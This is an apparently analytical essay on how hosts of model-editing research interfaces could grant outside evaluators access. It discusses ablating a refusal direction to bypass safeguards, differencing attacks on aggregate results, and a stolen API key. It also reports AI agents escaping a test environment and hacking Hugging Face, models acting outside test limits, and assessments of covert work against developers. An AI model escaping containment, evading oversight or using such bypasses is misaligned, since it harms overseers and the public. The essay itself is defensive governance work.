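Minimum group sizes stop a user from asking for the "average" of a single answer, but the user can still isolate one result by subtracting one count from another. Suppose the model answers 70 of 500 requests, and the user repeats the run with one request left out. If the count falls to 69, the model answered the missing request. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. The host could allow only fixed sets of requests,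 or reject a new set that is almost the same as an old one. It could also add a little random noise to each count, but it should then return the stored result for repeated queries so that the user can't average the noise away.

Limiting the number of bits returned doesn't limit how harmful the information is. If a scorer rates whether a dangerous procedure would work, a user can submit guesses until a single "yes" identifies the right one. On such subjects, a safer scorer would check only whether the model complied. Even then, a user needs very few bits to learn that a vector defeats refusal, and could try it anywhere else they have write access to the same model. Returning only measurements is therefore better at withholding harmful text than at keeping bypass methods secret.

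### Reading transcripts under supervision

If the measurements don't answer an important question, the host could let the researcher read a few transcripts without taking copies. Twenty randomly chosen responses might be enough to explain the result at strength 4. They needn't come from the most dangerous requests, because nonsense is as easy to recognise in a scam email as in an answer about pathogens. Random selection matters because a developer choosing the transcripts could leave out the embarrassing ones.

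Hurel and colleagues list controls that would suit this arrangement, including computing environments that block exports, reviewed session logs, and rules for storing and destroying transcripts. A reader could still remember a short passage, so the host might withhold answers where even a few details would be dangerous.

Outside investigators worked under comparable conditions after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance is more credible from the investigators than it would be from the company. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigation covered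 only seven questions agreed in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to have much more access for a thorough inquiry, including running the models themselves, interviewing staff, and seeing complete transcripts or reconstructing the incidents in their original environments. METR also wants them to be able to run classifiers over the training data. Investigators could then measure, without anyone outside the company reading all the data, how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

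## Deciding who may use which operations

A research interface can offer different operations to different people. A doctoral student studying verb agreement and an evaluator testing an unreleased model for biological risks may both need to ablate a direction. The student can do this on an older model with approved sentences, but the evaluator needs to use the unreleased model and send it requests about pathogens.

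Four groups of users are likely to apply:

| Group | Usual purpose | Who answers for misuse | What they can often use already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators | Testing a developer's safety claims, often before release | Their organisation, under a contract | Unreleased models, sometimes with reduced safeguards |
| Vetted academics | Studying how models work and publishing the results | The researcher and the university | Public products and open-weight models |
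| Independent researchers | Similar research, or looking for faults that nobody hired them to find | The researcher alone | Public products and open-weight models |
| The public | Learning and curiosity | Whoever registered the account, if the details are real | Public products and open-weight models |

For safety bypass, the last column matters most, because the risk an interface adds depends on what its users could already do. Academics are no different from the public in this respect, since a university post doesn't give them access to a model with reduced safeguards. The case for giving them more operations therefore has to rest on accountability. A university can confirm who they are, investigate a complaint and discipline them.

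Some people have access to more permissive models than others in their group. Hurel and colleagues describe Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI vets security researchers and gives those it approves such models. An independent researcher in the programme may already get help with hacking that most professors cannot get.

### The redundancy argument

An evaluator who already holds a safeguard-reduced model gains little from ablating refusal. In an invented example, the ordinary version of a model answers 2% of harmful requests, or 97% once a user ablates refusal, and the safeguard-reduced version answers 95%. Permission to ablate then adds 95 percentage points for someone with only the ordinary version, but 2 points for an evaluator who holds both. The evaluator's real gain could be zero, since ablation does not always remove refusal completely.

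Developers do supply outside evaluators with models that have lowered safeguards. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) said in August that some outside cybersecurity evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability.

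European rules also encourage this kind of access. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Hurel and colleagues quote its commitment to give independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". They explain that this includes internal model components and unmitigated versions where appropriate. An evaluator with both would be close to the ideal case for the redundancy argument. However, Hurel and colleagues note that the Code does not define "appropriate access", and a developer could let evaluators read internal components without letting them change them.

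The argument also depends on which safeguards the developer has reduced. METR does not define "railfree". If the term means that OpenAI switched off the filters but left refusal training in place, the model would still refuse many requests, so ablation would add a lot of risk. A version with reduced safeguards on hacking requests may likewise still refuse to discuss pathogens.

A model that never refuses may still lack an ability that an edit could restore, such as knowledge the developer suppressed through unlearning. An evaluator who recovered that knowledge by steering would gain something the unedited model doesn't provide. The argument also doesn't cover the risk to trade secrets.

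### Stolen keys and larger groups

Someone could steal an evaluator's access. METR (2026) reports that an attacker took one of its API keys, the secret codes that let software use a model. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal server running AI agents, and a flaw in the researcher's AI-written app silently turned off the login check. The attacker asked an agent for the key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over the next three weeks.

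That key worked only with public models, because the researcher had no access to sensitive ones. METR keeps keys to non-public models, and to models without production safeguards, behind stricter barriers. In May 2026, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money, and may have wanted access to frontier models. The hackers tried to phish staff and used AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR found no sign that the hackers reached non-public data, although it had accidentally put some outputs from sensitive models in a database that a bug exposed.

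The redundancy argument still holds if someone steals a key that covers both the safeguard-reduced model and the editing tools. The thief already has a model that answers harmful requests, so ablation adds as little for the thief as for the evaluator. But it is good security practice to issue a separate key for each job. A key that only allows ablation on the ordinary version adds little for its owner, who also has the safeguard-reduced model, yet it gives a thief a complete safety bypass. A host should therefore judge each key by what a stranger could do with it alone.

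The argument applies to individuals, not to whole organisations. If six people at an evaluation company use the safeguard-reduced model but the host gives editing rights to all 30 of the company's staff, the other 24 gain a bypass they did not have. Similarly, if the evaluators' access to the safeguard-reduced model ends after two weeks but their editing rights last six months, the editing rights are redundant for only two weeks. The host could prevent both problems by giving the two permissions to the same people with the same expiry date.

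Some evaluators never receive a model with reduced safeguards, perhaps because their task is to test the finished product. Permission to ablate refusal could make a large difference for them, as it could for academics and the public. If the hosted model is more capable than the open-weight alternatives, the host would need to restrict the vectors, texts or results.

Safeguard-reduced access is already a substantial risk, even without editing. OpenAI reported that two testing partners had found incidents in which recent models acted outside the intended limits of a test, and it attributed the incidents to a combination of test settings, controls and the models' growing abilities. Editing may add only a little to the existing risk of such access.

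### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic announced arrangements for outside evaluators, which Reuters describes as three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details and the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

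METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

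These tiers mainly govern what evaluators can learn and publish, so a host could not use them to decide which edits to allow. SecureBio might not need to edit activations to review a chapter of a report, whereas a first-tier evaluator with one narrow question about a model's internals might need to ablate a direction. A research interface would need separate permissions for operations.

Keeping the architecture secret would also limit what an evaluator could edit. A user can steer a feature from a catalogue without knowing which layer it belongs to or how many numbers each activation contains, but a user who supplies their own vector must know how many, because the vector has to be the same length as the activation.

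### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi quotes the terms at length, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions from during training), training data, monitoring systems | Four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
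| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

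OpenAI and METR also plan a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with access to more models.

Goodfire is the assessor most likely to edit activations, since its Ember service offered steering. OpenAI's announcement describes Goodfire using its platform to "analyze model internals". IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, says Goodfire will have access to internal signals from training and will look for problems that conventional monitoring might miss. Read access would be enough for all of this. Debugging often involves changing something to see whether the fault disappears, so Goodfire may well have write access too, but neither account confirms it.

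The same uncertainty applies to METR. Its agreement with OpenAI covers "elicitation experiments", which try to bring out hidden behaviour and may use only prompts. At Anthropic, METR's access resembles that of staff who assess risks, and Anthropic steers models in its own safety tests. METR may therefore be able to repeat the experiments on test awareness, but Reuters does not mention editing. The reported terms for both companies cover publication, redaction and contact with staff in some detail, but not which vectors an assessor may add, how strongly, or what text it may take away. They therefore offer little precedent for a host writing such rules.

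### Who controls the scope

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a start, but notes that none of them includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety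 commitments.

Some of the critics who say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's promise are not neutral. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued the company, and three of the most prominent critics are safety researchers it recently fired. But the limits they object to appear in the companies' own announcements.

OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also says, according to Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Apollo's terms give it some protection. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent evidence before publishing something it learned in conversation with an employee. If OpenAI declines to give one,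 Apollo can say so.

Earlier evaluations gave the developer more formal control over what evaluators could publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The arrangement at Anthropic, which gives the company no veto over publication, is an improvement.

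The attacks on METR show that developers have reasons to limit access. Those reasons support limits on model access and downloads more strongly than limits on whom an evaluator may interview. They also do not justify letting developers choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern at both companies.

Whoever decides which operations a research interface allows would also decide which experiments outsiders can run. A developer could reject a request to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested because the edit might enable misuse, or because the result might embarrass the developer, and outsiders could not tell which. The host could make it harder to reject requests merely to avoid embarrassment by requiring the developer to name the specific risk and say whether a narrower experiment, such as one that returns only the rate of misbehaviour, would remove it.

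### Controls on people

Hurel and colleagues divide controls for evaluator access into technical, procedural and contractual ones. They assign every technical control to the developer and treat nearly all the others as a joint responsibility. The theft of METR's key suggests that this division is too simple, since the technical failure happened on a server belonging to one of the evaluator's own researchers.

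Their list includes security screening for staff, multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, small devices a user must have to log in. Screening establishes who someone is when they apply, and a hardware key gives some assurance that the same person is still using the account months later. Neither works well if students in a laboratory share one account, so each person should have their own.

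Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting access to the scope of an approved evaluation. An interface's software could enforce those limits. For example, it might let the verb-agreement project ablate up to 20 directions in one model, using 500 approved sentences, for three months. A reviewer would then only have to judge whether those permissions suit the project, and the researcher would have to apply again before testing requests about weapons.

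Permissions should end automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend using credentials that expire and searching for dormant accounts, and METR has shortened the life of its credentials. But short-lived credentials may not stop an attacker who controls the user's computer. In the March theft, the attacker installed a separate login key on the researcher's server. If that server had renewed its model credentials automatically, the attacker could have kept collecting new ones. Requiring the user to touch a hardware key at each renewal would prevent that.

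Session logs help only if someone can recognise unusual activity. METR missed the theft for weeks partly because its researchers often use models heavily and are used to seeing errors. METR also was not paying for the access, so no bill or spending limit revealed the problem. A host that knows the verb-agreement project needs about 200 runs a day can raise an alert at 2,000. The host can also check for repeated blocked answers, or for many different vectors applied to the same request.

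The logs would contain researchers' unpublished ideas and private test questions. A developer that could read all the logs might train its next model on the questions or prepare a response to a critical paper before the paper was published. An independent operator could keep the full logs and send the developer only alerts, with more detail if a reviewer found evidence of misuse.

Researchers would also have to report dangerous findings. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about dual-use capabilities within a fixed number of hours. For an interface, the same duty could cover a harmless-looking vector that defeats refusal on many subjects. The developer needs a deadline too, perhaps 90 days to fix the problem, after which the researcher may publish the finding but not the vector. Without that deadline, the developer could use the reporting process to suppress findings.

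A safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith work, would protect people who follow these rules. Hurel and colleagues include such provisions in their list. Without one, a researcher who tests refusal could lose access under terms like those of Anthropic's 2024 steering service.

A useful safe harbour would cover approved tests of refusal, accidental bypasses that the user reports promptly, and publication of unwelcome results. It would not cover sharing a key, running unapproved requests or using a harmful answer. The developer's own staff may need similar protection. thezvi reports that OpenAI fired the three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may have made other employees more reluctant to speak to evaluators.

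### What vetting costs

Vetting reduces the number of malicious users and makes those who get through easier to trace, but it cannot guarantee that everyone admitted will behave. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A hosted interface doesn't give users the weights, but an approved user could still leak harmful text or a method for defeating the model's refusals.

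Vetting also turns away honest people, and because most applicants are honest, even a fairly accurate process may reject many more of them than malicious ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom five intend misuse. The host rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones:

malicious applicants rejected = 5 × 0.8 = 4

honest applicants rejected = 995 × 0.1 ≈ 100

The host turns away about 25 honest researchers for each malicious one it turns away, and still admits one malicious user. Vetting this strict could be worthwhile for unrestricted ablation on a model that can plan new kinds of cyberattack, but it would be a poor choice for steering grammar features in a model that open-weight models have overtaken. The strictness of the vetting should therefore depend on the operation and the model.

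A host is unlikely to reject honest applicants at random. A reviewer may find it easier to approve someone from a famous university or a company the developer already works with. A known critic may seem more likely to cause trouble, and a developer could call that worry a security concern. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Favouring familiar applicants would also make outside research less useful, because people who share a developer's assumptions are less likely to notice its mistakes.

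Security requirements can also be too expensive for small institutions. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators should pass a security assessment before receiving access. METR had a recognised security certification, and after its two incidents it hired a security lead and paid for more outside help. A small university group could not afford to do the same for one experiment. The host can reduce this burden by keeping the work on its own servers. If researchers use a locked-down browser session and can export only approved measurements, the host has less need to inspect their laboratory's computers.

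Some exclusions are outside the host's control because governments restrict access to certain models. Others come from funding, as with the NDIF computers reserved for users with an American affiliation or collaborator. A host could at least publish these rules so that people who cannot qualify do not waste weeks on an application.

### Published criteria and appeals

Published criteria would make it easier to tell a security decision from a commercial one. For each group of operations, the host could list the evidence of identity it accepts, the security it requires, the purposes it allows and the time it will take to decide. An independent researcher might offer past publications and two referees instead of a university post. The host could also publish how many applications it rejected, by type of institution and reason for rejection.

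A malicious applicant could read the same criteria and write a convincing proposal. This is a reason to rely on requirements that are hard to fake, such as a supervisor the host can call, and to keep the details of automated monitoring secret. Keeping the admission rules secret would hinder honest newcomers more than anyone who could learn the rules from a friend already admitted.

Each rejected applicant should receive a reason specific enough to help them revise the proposal, such as "the project asks for full text when a refusal rate would do" rather than just "security concerns". Hurel and colleagues' list of controls includes no appeals process, but Anthropic's terms for METR could serve as a partial model. They allow METR to publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the withheld information. Applicants could similarly be free to publish that they were rejected and why.

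Public complaint works better for a well-known evaluator than for a doctoral student, so there should also be a formal appeal to a panel of people who do not work for the developer. The panel would need at least one security specialist and one researcher who understands the experiment. It could overturn decisions about a person's access, but the developer would still decide whether its newest model was ready for outside users to edit.

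A shared interface makes the choice of decision-maker more important. If each of five developers could veto any applicant, and each independently rejected 10% of honest ones, only 59% would get through:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Developers' decisions would probably overlap, so the real loss might be smaller. It would still be better for the operator to check each person's identity once and for each developer to decide only about projects on its own models. One company's veto would then not prevent a critic from studying other companies' models.

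Appeals also need to be fast when the research could affect a decision to release a model. While the panel considers the case, the host could let the applicant steer features from the approved catalogue, or prepare the experiment on an open-weight model so it is ready to run.
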